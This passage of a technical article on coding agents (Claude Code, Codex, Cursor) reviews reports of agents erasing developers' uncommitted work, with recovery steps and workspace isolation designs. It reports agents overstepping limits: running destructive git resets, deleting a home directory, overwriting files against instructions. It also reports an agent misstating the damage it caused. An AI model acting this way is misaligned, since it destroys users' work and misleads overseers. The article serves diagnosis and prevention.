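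Two pages by yurukusa describe similar reports on the same tracker. *Prevent Claude Code git reset --hard Disasters* cites issue 37888, in which a user lost manual edits in more than 30 files to `git checkout --` or `git restore`. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* describes three more reports, which unconnected users filed between 25 April and 8 May 2026. The first page promotes a tool that blocks such commands, so its author has a reason to collect bad examples. Anthropic has changed Claude Code's auto mode, in which the agent asks for approval less often, to block `git reset --hard` and several similar commands when the user did not ask to discard local work. This change is the closest thing to a fix for these cases, though nothing shows that any of the reports prompted it.

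An agent can also discard a person's work by copying files over it. *Codex overwrote months of my local project work* recounts a 2026 case in which a user gave Codex a link to the public repository of a personal project almost a year old. The user warned that the code there was months out of date and asked whether Codex could update from it or use it. Codex cloned the old repository into the local folder and replaced the newer work. The approval setting was "Approve for me", which the user understood to require asking before any action detected as potentially unsafe. The user searched git's records, the editor's history, earlier versions of the files and the disk, but recovered nothing. No one from OpenAI replied in the thread. This case is a misread instruction rather than interference in the narrow sense, because "Update from that" is ambiguous and an agent that took it literally would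 have treated replacing the files as its task.

The largest loss happened in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Claude Code was clearing out a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. The clean-up followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with git's stored copies. The developer had told the agent to leave the working files alone. TechRadar's account relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but as described, the loss was a side effect of deleting something else, and the agent did not reverse anyone's edit.

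### Several agents in one working tree

Many products let one agent start others, called subagents, that work in parallel. Agents that share a working tree can overwrite one another's changes as well as the person's.

In August 2026, a Cursor user reported losing work during a large refactoring of a Java desktop program. The working tree had substantial uncommitted changes, and the user had told the agent to keep going until it finished every item on its list. According to *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, the main agent started several subagents that worked on overlapping files and overwrote one another's edits. An attempt to repair the damage with `git reset --hard` and a `git clean` style clean-up then removed the user's earlier uncommitted work, along with files containing the project's rules for AI agents, which had never been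 committed. The agent began rewriting the missing code without first asking how to recover it.

Cursor's staff told the user that the cause was "on our side, not your setup". They said that nothing coordinates where subagents in the same tree write, and that auto-run had let the destructive commands run unattended. They logged the report but announced no fix. The explanation is plausible, but the user wrote only that the reset and clean-up "were reported", and the thread contains no log of either command. On this account, the overlapping edits were a side effect of agents not seeing each other's changes, and the reset was a side effect of an agent trying to return to a working state.

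*A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes a smaller case with better evidence, including a timeline and a way to reproduce it. On 15 September 2026, a Claude Code subagent added 25 draft posts to a tracked file while the main agent was in the middle of a rebase, which replays local commits on top of newer ones from the server. One commit conflicted, and the main agent ran `git rebase --skip`, which git suggests at that point. Skipping a commit also resets the tracked files, so all 25 drafts disappeared, while 26 new media files survived because git wasn't tracking them. The subagent happened to have left a copy of the drafts outside the repository.

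No person's edit was lost in that case, but one easily could have been. The reproduction creates a conflict in a throwaway repository and replaces the subagent with three `echo` commands, so it needs no AI. A developer typing into the same file during the conflict would lose their lines the same way. Both agents followed their instructions and git's hints, and it isn't obvious from the name `--skip` that it discards uncommitted work. A list of dangerous commands that covers only `reset`, `restore`, `checkout` and `clean` would omit `--skip`.

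### Losses that the editor may have caused

In the last group of cases, the model may have played no part in the loss. The best-documented case happened on 28 March 2026, two and a half hours into a user's session in Cursor 2.6.21. At 22:05:10 something ran `git stash`, which reverted 45 changed files to the last commit. The agent continued without its earlier changes. The user later found the stash, recovered the work and posted the evidence in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*.

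According to the logs, the agent was 28 seconds into a reply in which it only read and searched files, with no terminal commands or subagents running. The editor's git extension, which checks the repository every few seconds, logged uncommitted changes at 22:05:07 and a clean working tree at 22:05:12, with no stash or reset of its own in between. The reset in the user's title was probably not a separate command, since `git stash` finishes with a reset. The user also tested whether the trigger might be Cursor summarising a long conversation when the context fills up. They changed 13 files and filled the context until Cursor summarised the conversation, but no stash appeared.

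Cursor's staff said the cause was apparently a bug, part of a known class of issues, in which an internal operation had run git commands without asking. They said it was not the checkpoint feature, which doesn't use git. After seeing the logs, they said the evidence ruled out several possibilities, but they did not name the operation. The thread ends with a promise of updates.

If the logs are complete, the model did not request the command, and the most likely cause is a tool fault. But the logs don't prove that the command came from Cursor. Cursor uploaded 25 files in the same second, which the user took as a sign that the editor had run a batch operation. Cursor could equally have been reacting to files that another program had just changed.

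Users and staff did find the cause of a second fault. In January 2026, a user reported in *AI code changes immediately revert on specific files* that the agent's edits to certain files vanished as soon as they appeared, whichever model was in use. The agent's tools still reported success. Staff first suspected a cloud-storage program or an automatic formatter, but the user ruled out both. The user then found that the edits vanished when the same file was open in a normal tab and in the tab for Agent Review, a feature that looks for problems in the code. Staff confirmed the bug and sent the developers the steps to reproduce it. They gave the same explanation in *Agent code changes are automatically deleted*, where they said a fix was under way, and in *Agent changes in non-opened file revert on file open*.

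This is a tool fault, and the edits it erased were the agent's own. The case matters for judging other reports because a user who sees code return to an old version can easily blame the model for a tool fault.

A third fault apparently affected handwritten code as well. In *Cursor randomly reverts code without consent*, a user of Cursor 1.7.52 complained that saved files went back to earlier versions or ended up nearly empty, whether the code in them was typed or generated. Staff thought this resembled a known problem in which stopping the agent reverts changes, and asked whether the user had pressed Stop, but the user didn't answer. In *Stopping agent reverts changes*, another user had traced the same kind of loss to that button. When they pressed it while the agent was writing its closing summary, edits the agent had already made would disappear. In *Cursor randomly reverts code without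 consent... recurring*, staff said the team was working on the problem and asked for details of a case with several agents running at once.

### How reliable the explanations are

Agents helped write some of these accounts. The user who lost 45 files to a stash said Cursor had collected all the debugging information. That user also posted a rule telling future agents to stop if they found a stash. The rule named the checkpoint feature as the cause, although Cursor's staff had already said checkpoints weren't involved. The log entries in an account can be accurate even where the explanation is wrong.

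A user of Cursor 1.7.54 found that finished work kept disappearing overnight and asked the agent about it. The agent replied that it had earlier run `git restore` on six files and said, "I destroyed the uncommitted versions". Cursor's staff matched the report to a known issue. Later in the thread, *Cursor has been reverting changes committed multiple times*, the user explained that the problem appeared to lie with Xcode, Apple's development program, and the location of the files. The user restored everything from the chat. The agent may well have run the command, but its account of the damage was wrong, and apparently so was the match with a known issue.

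Cursor staff use "known issue" for problems as different as destructive git commands, the Stop button and the review tab, so the phrase shows only that Cursor had heard similar complaints before. The lack of announced fixes doesn't show that the problems remain, because many threads on Cursor's forum close automatically 22 days after the last reply and wouldn't mention a fix released after that.

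## Finding out who undid an edit and getting it back

Searching the developer's own machine usually gives better evidence of what happened than asking the agent, so it is a better place to start. It often turns up the lost text as well. In the Xcode case, the agent claimed to have destroyed work that had apparently gone missing for another reason. Neither the evidence on the machine nor the lost text lasts long, because Git eventually deletes data that nothing refers to, editors drop old versions of files, and a running agent can overwrite what is left.

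### Stop the agent and copy the folder

The first step is to stop the agent from running anything else, including subagents and scheduled tasks. An agent that notices the damage may try to repair it, and in the Java refactoring case the repair apparently removed the user's work. If the agent is already idle, it is safer to make the copy first, because some Cursor users lost edits by pressing Stop. The editor should stay open because its undo history may contain the lost text and often disappears when the file is closed.

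The copy should contain the whole project folder, including the hidden `.git` folder, and be stored outside the project. On Mac or Linux, `cp -a` preserves the files' modification times, so you can still see which files changed in the same second.

A backup branch is not enough, because it is in the same repository. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, buildersitch describes a session in which Claude Code rewrote a project's history and left 7 of about 32 commits. Claude Code had made a backup branch first, but the rewrite changed that too, and nobody had pushed the code to a server.

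### Read the agent's transcript

Most harnesses record each session. Claude Code keeps its transcripts under `~/.claude/projects`, in files with one entry per line. These files are outside the project folder, so they need to be copied separately. It's best to do this early, because Claude Code has a `claude project purge` command, which Anthropic's *Week 18 · April 27* (2026) describes as cleaning up a project's local state.

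Opening the session transcripts directly is better than relying on a tool that summarises them. Wynelson94 built a program for recalling past Claude Code sessions and asked it about a project from earlier the same day. It found no history, although four transcripts were on disk, one from a 2,526-line session.

The search should cover destructive git commands, including `git rebase --skip`, as well as `rm`, `mv`, `cp` and any write to the lost file. Sometimes a single command is enough to identify the cause. Willison (2025) quotes a case in which Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The log contained `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` is the user's entire home directory.

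A transcript records only the model's requests and their results, not commands that the harness, an editor extension or another program ran on its own. If the agent started a script, the transcript may show the script's name but not the git commands inside it. So if a transcript contains no destructive command, the model probably didn't undo the edit, but the harness still could have.

The transcript may also hold the lost text. If the agent read file B after the developer raised the timeout to 60, the result of that read contains the developer's version.

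### Search git

`git reflog` lists the commits that HEAD has pointed to in this copy of the repository, newest first, with a short note on what moved it. Adding `--date=iso` shows the times. After the reset in the example, the top line would end in `reset: moving to HEAD`. The note doesn't include the `--hard` option, so a reset that didn't change any files leaves the same note, as does `git stash`. `git restore`, `git clean` and `git checkout -- <path>` don't move HEAD, so they leave no entry.

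The reflog is most useful for committed work. In *Some things are never truly lost*, Saidi (2026) describes accidentally resetting a branch to `main` and then force-pushing it, which removed two weeks of work from the branch locally and on GitHub. Git still had the commits. Running `git branch rescue <hash>` creates a new branch at the old position without changing any files. After a commit drops off its branch, git keeps its reflog entries for 30 days by default. A commenter on Hacker News adds that GitHub's website and API can also recover a branch after a forced push.

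`git stash list` shows each stash with the branch and commit it came from. `git stash apply` restores the changes and keeps the stash, so it is safer than `git stash pop`. An empty list doesn't prove that nobody stashed anything, because somebody may have dropped the entry. The list doesn't name the program that created a stash, but staff in the *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* thread asked for it in the hope of finding the trigger.

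`git fsck --lost-found` finds stored data that nothing in the repository refers to and writes it to `.git/lost-found`. It can find a dropped stash, or the contents of a file that somebody staged and then lost. The file contents appear under a long hash instead of a file name, so the quickest way to find the setting from file B is to search that folder for "timeout". They have no author attached, and git's routine clean-up can delete such data once it is two weeks old.

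In the example, none of these commands would recover the new timeout, because the developer had never staged, stashed or committed it. `git fsck` is still worth running, because the agent may have staged the developer's file along with its own.

### Check the editor, snapshots and backups

The editor is the most likely place to recover an edit that was never saved in git. VS Code and editors built on it, such as Cursor, have a Timeline view that lists earlier saved versions of a file. It covers files the developer saved in that editor, but not files changed only in another program. To recover a deleted file such as `notes.txt`, the developer can search the saved versions by name with the command "Local History: Find Entry to Restore".

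Cursor's staff recommended a similar search in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* and advised doing it before further changes overwrote anything. They suggested Windows's file history for files that `git clean` had deleted, and Cursor's checkpoints, the snapshots its harness takes, for files the agent had edited in that session. File B might not be in such a snapshot, since the agent never edited it.

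A backup may miss edits made since it last ran, but it is still more dependable than an agent's offer to recreate the work. A commenter in the Hacker News thread recalls several incidents in which Claude deleted something, offered to reconstruct it and couldn't, but Time Machine, the backup program on Macs, had the files.

These sources also help show when the edit was lost. If the Timeline has a version with 60 saved at 14:02 and the file on disk changed at 14:05, the developer needs to check only those three minutes of the transcript.

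### Claude Code issue 40710

On 29 March 2026, a user of Claude Code 2.1.87 on macOS 15.4 reported that the program was running `git fetch origin` and `git reset --hard origin/main` on their project every ten minutes. According to AIToolly's *Claude Code Bug Report* (2026), the reflog contained more than 95 of these resets, at times such as 21:49:09, 21:59:09 and 22:09:09. Each reset discarded any uncommitted changes to tracked files.

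mthwsjc_ (2026) posted the issue to Hacker News that evening under the title *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo every 10 mins*. The next day, Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, repeated the charge as fact and proposed improvements to Claude Code's supposed synchronisation feature. AIToolly called the resets a recurring background task in the program's core.

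About three hours after the Hacker News post, a commenter called Jarred reported finding no code in Claude Code that runs the command. Jarred guessed that the user had set up a repeating prompt with Claude Code's `/loop` command or had asked Claude to create a scheduled task. In either case, the agent would still have caused the resets, but on the user's instructions.

Within eleven hours of the post, the reporter identified the real cause as "a bug in a tool I built that was running locally for testing". The tool was configured to use the reporter's working directory. It regularly checked the remote repository and reset the directory to match it each time. Zhang adds that the tool used GitPython, a Python library for controlling git. Claude Code played no part, so the loss was not interference by the agent, a side effect of its work, or a fault in its tools.

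The resets themselves were real, and the reporter had gathered a lot of evidence about them. All of it fitted both explanations.

| Observation | If Claude Code ran the resets | If another program ran them |
|---|---|---|
| More than 95 resets at ten-minute intervals | Claude Code has a timer | The other program has a timer |
| A test change to a tracked file vanished at the next reset | Expected | Expected |
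| Lock files appeared in `.git/refs` at the time of the reset | Its fetch updated the repository | Any program's fetch can do the same |
| Checks every 0.1 seconds found no git process | It used a git library internally | Git started and finished between two checks |
| Untracked files and separate worktrees survived | It reset only the main working tree | The tool's settings named only that folder |
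| Claude Code's program file contained code to fetch from `origin` | That code was part of the reset | That code had nothing to do with the resets |

The apparent absence of a git process was probably the most misleading evidence. The checks probably missed the processes because, as a Hacker News commenter pointed out, git commands can finish in less than 0.1 seconds. Bob took the absence as a sign that Claude Code was using a git library internally, but the GitPython library normally works by starting the ordinary git program.

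Some commenters suspected that Claude Code had written the report. One called both the issue and the update "clearly generated", though nobody established this.

### The checks that would have found the cause

After the retraction, a commenter suggested the simplest check, which was to close Claude Code for ten minutes. If another reset happened while it was closed, Claude Code could not have run it directly, though a scheduled task it had created earlier might have. If the resets stopped, that would suggest Claude Code was the cause but not prove it, since closing a terminal can also end other programs started there.

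The reporter may already have had the answer on disk. At ten-minute intervals, 95 resets take almost 16 hours. Claude Code's transcripts record when it was open, and comparing those hours with the reset times might have shown resets that happened while it was closed.

A more direct check is to log every git call along with the program that made it. Git has a built-in log for this, called Trace2. This command turns it on:

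`git config --global trace2.eventTarget /Users/me/git-trace.log`

The setting has to be global because, according to Git's manual, Trace2 ignores a repository's own configuration. Once it is set, each git process adds several records to the file. The "start" record contains the full command, including options such as `--hard` that the reflog leaves out. "def_repo" gives the folder, and "cmd_ancestry" lists the names of the parent programs, starting with the nearest. For the reporter's tool, that list would probably have started with Python, whereas for a reset run by Claude Code it would have included Claude Code's name.

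The manual warns that the list of parents may not be available on every system. In February 2026, less than two months before the report, Cheetham (2026), in *trace2*, submitted patches to add it on macOS, so the reporter's version of git may not have had it. As an alternative, some of the Hacker News commenters suggested putting a small script named `git` ahead of the real program on the system's search path to log each call before passing it on. The script can also record its parent, but it misses any program that calls git by its full path. Others suggested `strace` and bpftrace's `execsnoop`, which log system activity but are made for Linux, and the reporter was using a Mac.

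Trace2 has to be enabled before the loss, so it helps mainly when a problem repeats. It also doesn't record changes that a program makes through a library without starting git. The reflog would then show a reset with no matching entry in the trace, which narrows the search to programs that contain a Git library.

The name of the parent program still needs interpreting. A bug report on GitHub describes Claude Code regularly running `git status` and `git log` in the background, so its name will appear beside many harmless commands. In Cursor, the source control panel, the git extension and the agent can all call git, as staff explain in *Cursor stopped recognising git repositories after an update*, so seeing Cursor as the parent wouldn't show which of them ran the command.

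### Reading other people's reports

A reflog entry records an operation and when it happened, but not who ordered it. The underlying file also stores a name and an email address, but Git takes these from its settings, so a reset by an agent on the developer's machine normally carries the developer's name. Saidi's mistaken reset would have left the same kind of entry if an agent had run it.

Exact timing is better evidence, but it doesn't always identify the cause. In issue 40710, the resets came every ten minutes, at nine seconds past the minute. A model deciding when to reset would be unlikely to keep that schedule, so the pattern pointed to a timer, but it didn't show which program the timer belonged to. In *Cursor keeps re-writing many files in my project for no apparent reason*, Cursor's staff matched the rewrites to a five-minute pattern of restarts in the editor's log, but the log had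 no clear sign of the window reload they suspected.

The retraction doesn't rule out other resets by Claude Code. In the same Hacker News discussion, another user said that Claude stashed changes despite instructions not to, made a bulk replacement across many files, hit conflicts when it restored the stash, and then ran a hard reset. A single transcript showing those steps would be stronger evidence against the agent than the 95 reflog entries were.

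## Giving the agent and the person separate workspaces

Git can't recover an edit that nobody staged, committed or stashed, so it is safer to keep the agent away from such edits. Workspace ownership is a rule or mechanism that determines which files or directories the agent and the person may each change. It can be as loose as a habit of committing before each session, or as strict as having the agent work on another machine and send back proposed changes.

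### From a commit to a cloud sandbox

| Arrangement | Edits from before the session | Edits during the session | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit before the session | Recoverable from git | Exposed | Any command or write in the shared folder |
| Branch in the same folder | Recoverable if committed | Exposed | The same, though `main` keeps its history |
| Git worktree | Outside the agent's folder | Outside the agent's folder | The agent leaves its folder, or changes the branches and stashes that both folders share |
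| Separate clone or container | Outside the agent's folder | Outside the agent's folder | The clone and the original use the same database, or the container has access to the person's folder |
| Cloud sandbox | On another machine | On another machine | The agent pushes to a branch that other people use |

A commit takes seconds, and it would have saved the three days of work that one Cursor user lost to `git restore .`. The commit should include new files (`git add -A`), because `git clean` deletes untracked ones. It also keeps the old text if the agent later overwrites a file from a stale copy. It doesn't protect edits made after it, so in the example repository the timeout would still go back to 30. In the Windows case, the clean-up also deleted git's stored copies, so only a copy kept elsewhere would have helped.

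A branch separates commits, but the agent and the person still share one working tree. When somebody switches branches, git either carries uncommitted edits along or refuses to switch. All the reported losses of uncommitted work could therefore also happen on a branch. A branch does protect history, because an agent that resets or force-pushes its own branch leaves `main` where it was. But one of the 14 participants in *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of how people run several coding agents at once, kept to one branch at a time because "multiple branches gets too confusing too quickly".

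A git worktree is a second folder attached to the same repository, with its own files, index and checked-out branch. `git reset --hard`, `git restore .` and `git clean` affect only the folder they run in, so giving the agent its own worktree prevents most of the reported git losses. It also prevents the agent from overwriting the person's edits with a stale copy, or doing the "clean up" of other people's changes that the Codex user described, because the person's changes aren't in the agent's folder. In issue 40710, none of the resets affected separate worktrees.

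Worktrees help less when the person is correcting the agent's own code. To fix the date parser before the merge, the developer has to open the agent's worktree, so both are working in the same folder again. The developer's fixes could then disappear at the next prompt, as manual fixes did in Qoder and Cursor.

A worktree also works only if the agent stays in it. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, Claude Code blocks edits to the main checkout (the person's own folder), commands that run there, and git commands redirected there by options such as `git -C`. It also refuses a command if the command's text doesn't show where git would act. For PowerShell commands, it checks only the folder they run in. A thread titled *Parallel agents writes to the root repository instead of the worktree* appeared on Cursor's forum in January 2026.

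An agent that stays in its own worktree still shares the repository's `.git` directory with the person. For example, all worktrees use the same stash list, so running `git stash clear` in the agent's worktree also deletes the person's stashes.

A separate clone avoids that problem because it has its own `.git`. An agent with access to the whole disk can still reach the original, but running it in a container limits it to the folders it has been given. If one of these is the developer's working folder, the container protects the rest of the machine but not the developer's edits. The sandboxes built into Codex and Claude Code have the same limit. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) points out that they restrict where the agent can write, but the agent still changes the live working tree.

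In a cloud sandbox, the agent has no access to the developer's disk. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* says Codex's cloud threads clone the repository into an isolated environment. Cursor's cloud agents also work on a clone and can open a pull request, according to a reply in the forum thread *Working with Worktrees in Cursor*. A forced push could still remove a colleague's commits from the server, unless the server rejects forced pushes to that branch.

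### The worktree procedure in the example repository

The developer starts in a folder called `project`, on the branch `main`, with nothing uncommitted. Two commands create the agent's folder and move into it:

```
git worktree add ../project-agent -b fix-dates
cd ../project-agent
```

The new folder contains files A and B as of the last commit, on a new branch called `fix-dates`. The developer installs the project's dependencies there and starts the agent.

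Back in `project`, the developer raises the timeout in file B to 60 and starts `notes.txt`. The agent's first fix breaks more tests, and it runs `git reset --hard`. This time the command resets only the files in `project-agent`, where the timeout was 30 anyway. The second fix works, and the agent commits it:

```
git add A
git commit -m "Fix date parsing"
```

The developer then commits their own work, reviews the agent's branch and merges it:

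```
cd ../project
git add B notes.txt
git commit -m "Raise timeout, add notes"
git diff main...fix-dates
git merge fix-dates
```

The three dots limit the comparison to what the agent's branch has changed since it split from `main`. Without them, the diff would show the timeout going from 60 to 30, as if the agent had lowered it. The developer commits before merging because `git merge --abort`, which cancels a merge, can't always restore edits that were uncommitted when the merge began.

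When git merges the two branches, it compares each with the last commit they share. The timeout was 30 in that commit and is still 30 on the agent's branch, so only the developer has changed it, and git keeps 60. The outdated version of file B on the agent's branch therefore doesn't undo the developer's change. If both had worked in a single folder, git couldn't have distinguished the developer's changes from the agent's.

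Now suppose the agent had also changed the timeout, to 45, because one test was slow. Both branches have changed the same line, so git stops the merge and puts both versions into file B:

```
<<<<<<< HEAD
timeout = 60
=======
timeout = 45
>>>>>>> fix-dates
```

The conflict appears in the developer's folder after the agent has finished, and git has a committed copy of each version. The developer deletes the conflict markers and the unwanted line, then runs `git add B` and `git commit`. In a shared folder, whoever saved last would have overwritten the other's value without warning.

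Willison recommends having an agent resolve merge conflicts and run the tests before it completes the merge. That works well for most code, but it again lets the agent decide whether to keep the person's line, and the tests may not catch a wrong choice. For example, a test of date parsing won't detect a wrong timeout.

Two commands clean up afterwards:

```
git worktree remove ../project-agent
git branch -d fix-dates
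```

The first refuses to run if the folder contains uncommitted or untracked work, and the second refuses if the branch has unmerged commits.

### What the products do by default

The table combines information from Anthropic's page, OpenAI's *Worktrees*, Cursor's *Worktrees* and GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?*. The Codex CLI row relies on *Codex CLI Worktree Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan wrote in April that Codex CLI had no worktree management of its own.

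| Product | Where a new session works | How to get a separate copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, desktop app | Its own worktree | Automatic |
| Claude Code, terminal | The current folder | `claude --worktree <name>`; for a custom subagent, `isolation: worktree` |
| Codex app | The project folder or a worktree, as the user chooses | Select "Worktree"; scheduled automations in a git repository get one automatically |
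| Codex CLI | The current folder | `git worktree add`, by hand |
| Cursor, Agents Window | The main checkout or a worktree, as the user chooses | Start the agent in a worktree or move it into one |
| Cursor, editor | The open folder | `/worktree`, then `/apply-worktree` to bring the changes back |
| GitHub Copilot app | A new worktree | Automatic |

The products also start the copy from different points. Claude Code normally copies the default branch on the server, so the agent's copy lacks the developer's uncommitted edits and unpushed commits. A developer who commits without pushing before the session may therefore give the agent old code. Setting `worktree.baseRef` to `"head"` includes unpushed commits, but not uncommitted edits.

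If the developer picks a branch with uncommitted changes, the Codex app applies those changes to the new worktree. The agent then has the current text, but the unfinished edit exists in two places, and the merge may conflict if the developer keeps working on it.

### What a worktree lacks and what it still shares

Edits missing from the agent's worktree can cause the conflict that the worktree was meant to avoid. If the developer raised a timeout so that a test would pass but didn't commit the change, the agent sees that test fail and may set its own timeout.

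Ignored files are also missing from a new worktree. These often include the installed dependencies and `.env`, a file of passwords and addresses that many programs need to start. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting* warns that code may not run in a worktree until a setup script supplies these files. Claude Code copies any ignored files that match a list in `.worktreeinclude`, and Cursor runs the commands in `.cursor/worktrees.json`.

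Agents and developers working in separate folders can still share a database if `.env` is copied between them. One of Cursor's example configurations copies the file from the main checkout and then runs `npm run db:migrate`, which changes the structure of a database. If `.env` contains the address of the developer's database, the agent's migration changes that database. Git can't undo that, so the agent needs its own database as well as its own folder.

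If a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command in one worktree, the approval normally also applies in the main checkout and every other worktree of the repository. Approving `git reset --hard` in a disposable worktree would therefore also approve it in the folder where the developer keeps uncommitted work.

Creating the folder takes almost no time. In Zhao's measurements on a tree of 1,000 files (78 MB), `git worktree add` took 57 to 125 milliseconds and a local clone took 69 to 382, depending on the operating system and file system. Installing dependencies usually takes far longer, and each copy uses disk space, so the products delete old ones. Codex keeps its 15 most recent managed worktrees by default and saves a snapshot before deleting one. Claude Code's automatic clean-up skips worktrees that still contain changes. Cursor keeps 25 per machine, and its clean-up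 can also delete worktrees the developer made with `git worktree add`. A developer who corrects the agent's code in one of these folders should commit the correction promptly.

Zhao's system, Aegis OS, gives the agent a copy of the project folder as it stands, including uncommitted and untracked files but not `.git` or large build folders. When the agent finishes, Aegis OS merges its changes by comparing three versions of each changed file: the one the agent started from, the agent's current one, and the live one on the developer's disk. The merge therefore includes edits the developer saved but never committed. When three agents edited different parts of one file, merging preserved all three changes, while writing directly to the file preserved only one. Zhao tested his own system, and only with edits by agents, but the same comparison should work for a person's edits.

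### How often the postponed conflict causes trouble

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed the merges of 747 pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs by the same agent and 41.7% of pairs by different agents. Of these conflicts, 42% were structural, such as when one side deleted a file that the other changed. Structural conflicts are harder to resolve than conflicts over a single value, such as a timeout.

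A merge can also succeed but leave broken code. In one of Zhao's tests, one agent renamed a function while another added a call to the old name elsewhere in the file. Merging the changes line by line produced no conflict, but the result didn't compile. Compiling the merged version before accepting it caught the error in all ten trials, so tests should run again after the merge, even if they passed on both branches.

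Two studies disagree on whether worktrees improve the finished work when several agents divide up a job. Both used Commit0-Lite, a benchmark in which agents write Python libraries until the supplied tests pass. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) gave separate worktrees to a manager agent and up to four others, and had each agent resolve the conflicts it caused. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team scored 59.1%, against 53.1% for a single agent. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that design with the newer Sonnet 4.6, and the team scored 63.8%, against 66.4% for a single agent.

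Liu and colleagues' system keeps all the agents in one folder and rejects an agent's write if any file that agent has read has since changed. It scored 82.5%. With two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it scored higher than worktrees but lower than a single agent on the same measure, so whether it outperforms a single agent depends on the model.

No person took part in any of these experiments. Agents that split one job between them probably make conflicting edits more often than an agent fixing dates and a developer adjusting settings, so the figures are better evidence of how merges fail than of how often a developer would face a conflict.

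### Claims, locks and leases

People and agents who share a folder can divide up the files instead. A claim is a notice that one of them intends to change a file, and a lock makes everyone else's writes to it fail. A lease is a lock that expires, so an agent that crashes doesn't keep a file locked forever.

The simplest way to separate the work is a written agreement. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests putting one of four patterns in the project's instruction file: one session does all the writing, each session owns certain paths, each session has its own worktree, or a separate session or a person merges finished pieces one at a time. It calls worktrees the safest default for simultaneous changes. In practice, people commonly divide up the work, as 11 of the 14 participants in *ParallelPilot* did.

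Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, give a formula for how often parties collide if they don't divide the work. If N parties each pick one of K files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is

p = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If a person and an agent each choose one of five files to edit at random, the probability that they choose the same file is 1/5. In practice the probability is higher when the person is reading the agent's output, because they are then more likely to edit the file the agent is working on.

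In AgentRoom, agents claim files and send each other messages while a program merges their edits in a shared folder. An agent can still write to a file that another has claimed. Two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents built a financial ledger, and the same model graded the result from 0 to 1 against a fixed rubric. The average was 0.669 with claims and messages, 0.575 with only the shared folder, 0.544 for a single agent and 0.456 for two agents in separate folders. The last score is weak evidence about git worktrees, because when both agents had written the same file, the later version replaced the earlier one without a merge. Cho and Lee also couldn't establish how much of the gain came from the claims and messages and how much from the instructions to cooperate.

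Enforcing claims requires every write to go through one program. In *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), each worker, which can be a process controlled by a person, declares what it will change before it starts. If its declaration overlaps with another worker's, it waits its turn. Each new lease has a higher number, and the program rejects writes with an older number, so an agent can't write after its lease has passed to another worker. If the developer saves a file from an ordinary editor, the record of file states no longer matches the disk and the agent's next request fails, which protects the edit but stops the agent.

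Nikolaev tested six pairs of tasks. When the agents ran in parallel without any control, both tasks passed in two pairs. Strict claims made the tasks in every pair run one after the other, and both passed in all six pairs. When the tasks ran in sequence without claims, both passed in four. The gap between four and six may be chance, since the tasks ran in sequence either way, and Nikolaev calls the sample too small for comparisons.

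Locks can also apply to the person. In *Cassette-Editor* (2026), a video-editing system, the agent holds a lease on the whole project while it runs, and the program blocks the person's edits until the run ends or pauses. If the person edits during a pause, that run can't continue. In a coding tool, developers would rarely notice such a rule during a typical 20-second reply, but it could lock them out for almost an hour during the rare long runs that Baumann and colleagues logged.

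### The case for working in one directory

Separate workspaces make it harder to steer the agent by editing. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) studied designers working with an agent on the same visual canvas. The designers discovered preferences they hadn't thought of beforehand when they saw the agent's unfinished output, and they expressed them by editing while the agent continued. Likewise, a developer who sees the new parser read 03/04 as the third of April can change one line, which may be quicker and clearer than describing the problem in a prompt. If the agent works in its own worktree, the developer might not see the mistake until the merge, when the agent has already built other code on it.

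The study involved design work, and nobody appears to have measured how much code improves when people edit alongside an agent. Sharing one folder also has practical advantages, since some programs can run only once on a machine and developers like to test changes in their usual setup. The Codex app's Handoff feature is a compromise that moves a session and its code between the worktree and the developer's folder, but it doesn't move files that Git ignores.

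Taking turns may keep much of the benefit at less risk. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, agents worked in parallel without knowing of each other, and their changes were combined with a git merge. The result satisfied both requests in 14% of cases when the requests were contradictory and 54% when they were complementary. With open-weight models, the best parallel arrangement reached only 28% on contradictory requests, even when a model reconciled the changes, compared with 60% when one agent finished and handed over to the next. These were again agents, but a person who edits only between prompts is taking turns in much the same way.

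A worktree is better for long or unattended runs and for several agents at once, because the person isn't there to steer. One folder is reasonable for short exchanges that the developer is watching, if they wait for the agent to finish before editing and commit their correction before sending the next prompt. The agent may still restore its old line, as Cursor's did, but `git diff` will show the change and the developer's version will be in the commit.

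## Recording who changed what and undoing only the agent's part

Git doesn't record who made an uncommitted change, but the harness can, because every edit the agent makes with its file tools passes through the harness. A record of who made each change is called change attribution. It allows selective reversion, or undoing the agent's changes while leaving everyone else's in place.

Developers want such a record for ordinary review too. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of programming with AI, reports that participants had trouble telling AI edits from code they had typed themselves. One found it "annoying" when AI code was added among their own uncommitted changes, because the two were hard to separate later. Another wanted to see which sections were handwritten and which prompts had produced the rest.

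### Checking a file before writing to it

A staleness check stops the agent from writing to a file on the basis of an old copy.

1. When the agent reads a file, the harness stores the file's modification time or a hash, which is a short code computed from the contents.
2. Just before the agent writes to the file, the harness gets the same value again from the file on disk.
3. If the two values match, the harness makes the change and stores the new value. If they differ, it returns an error that tells the model to read the file again.

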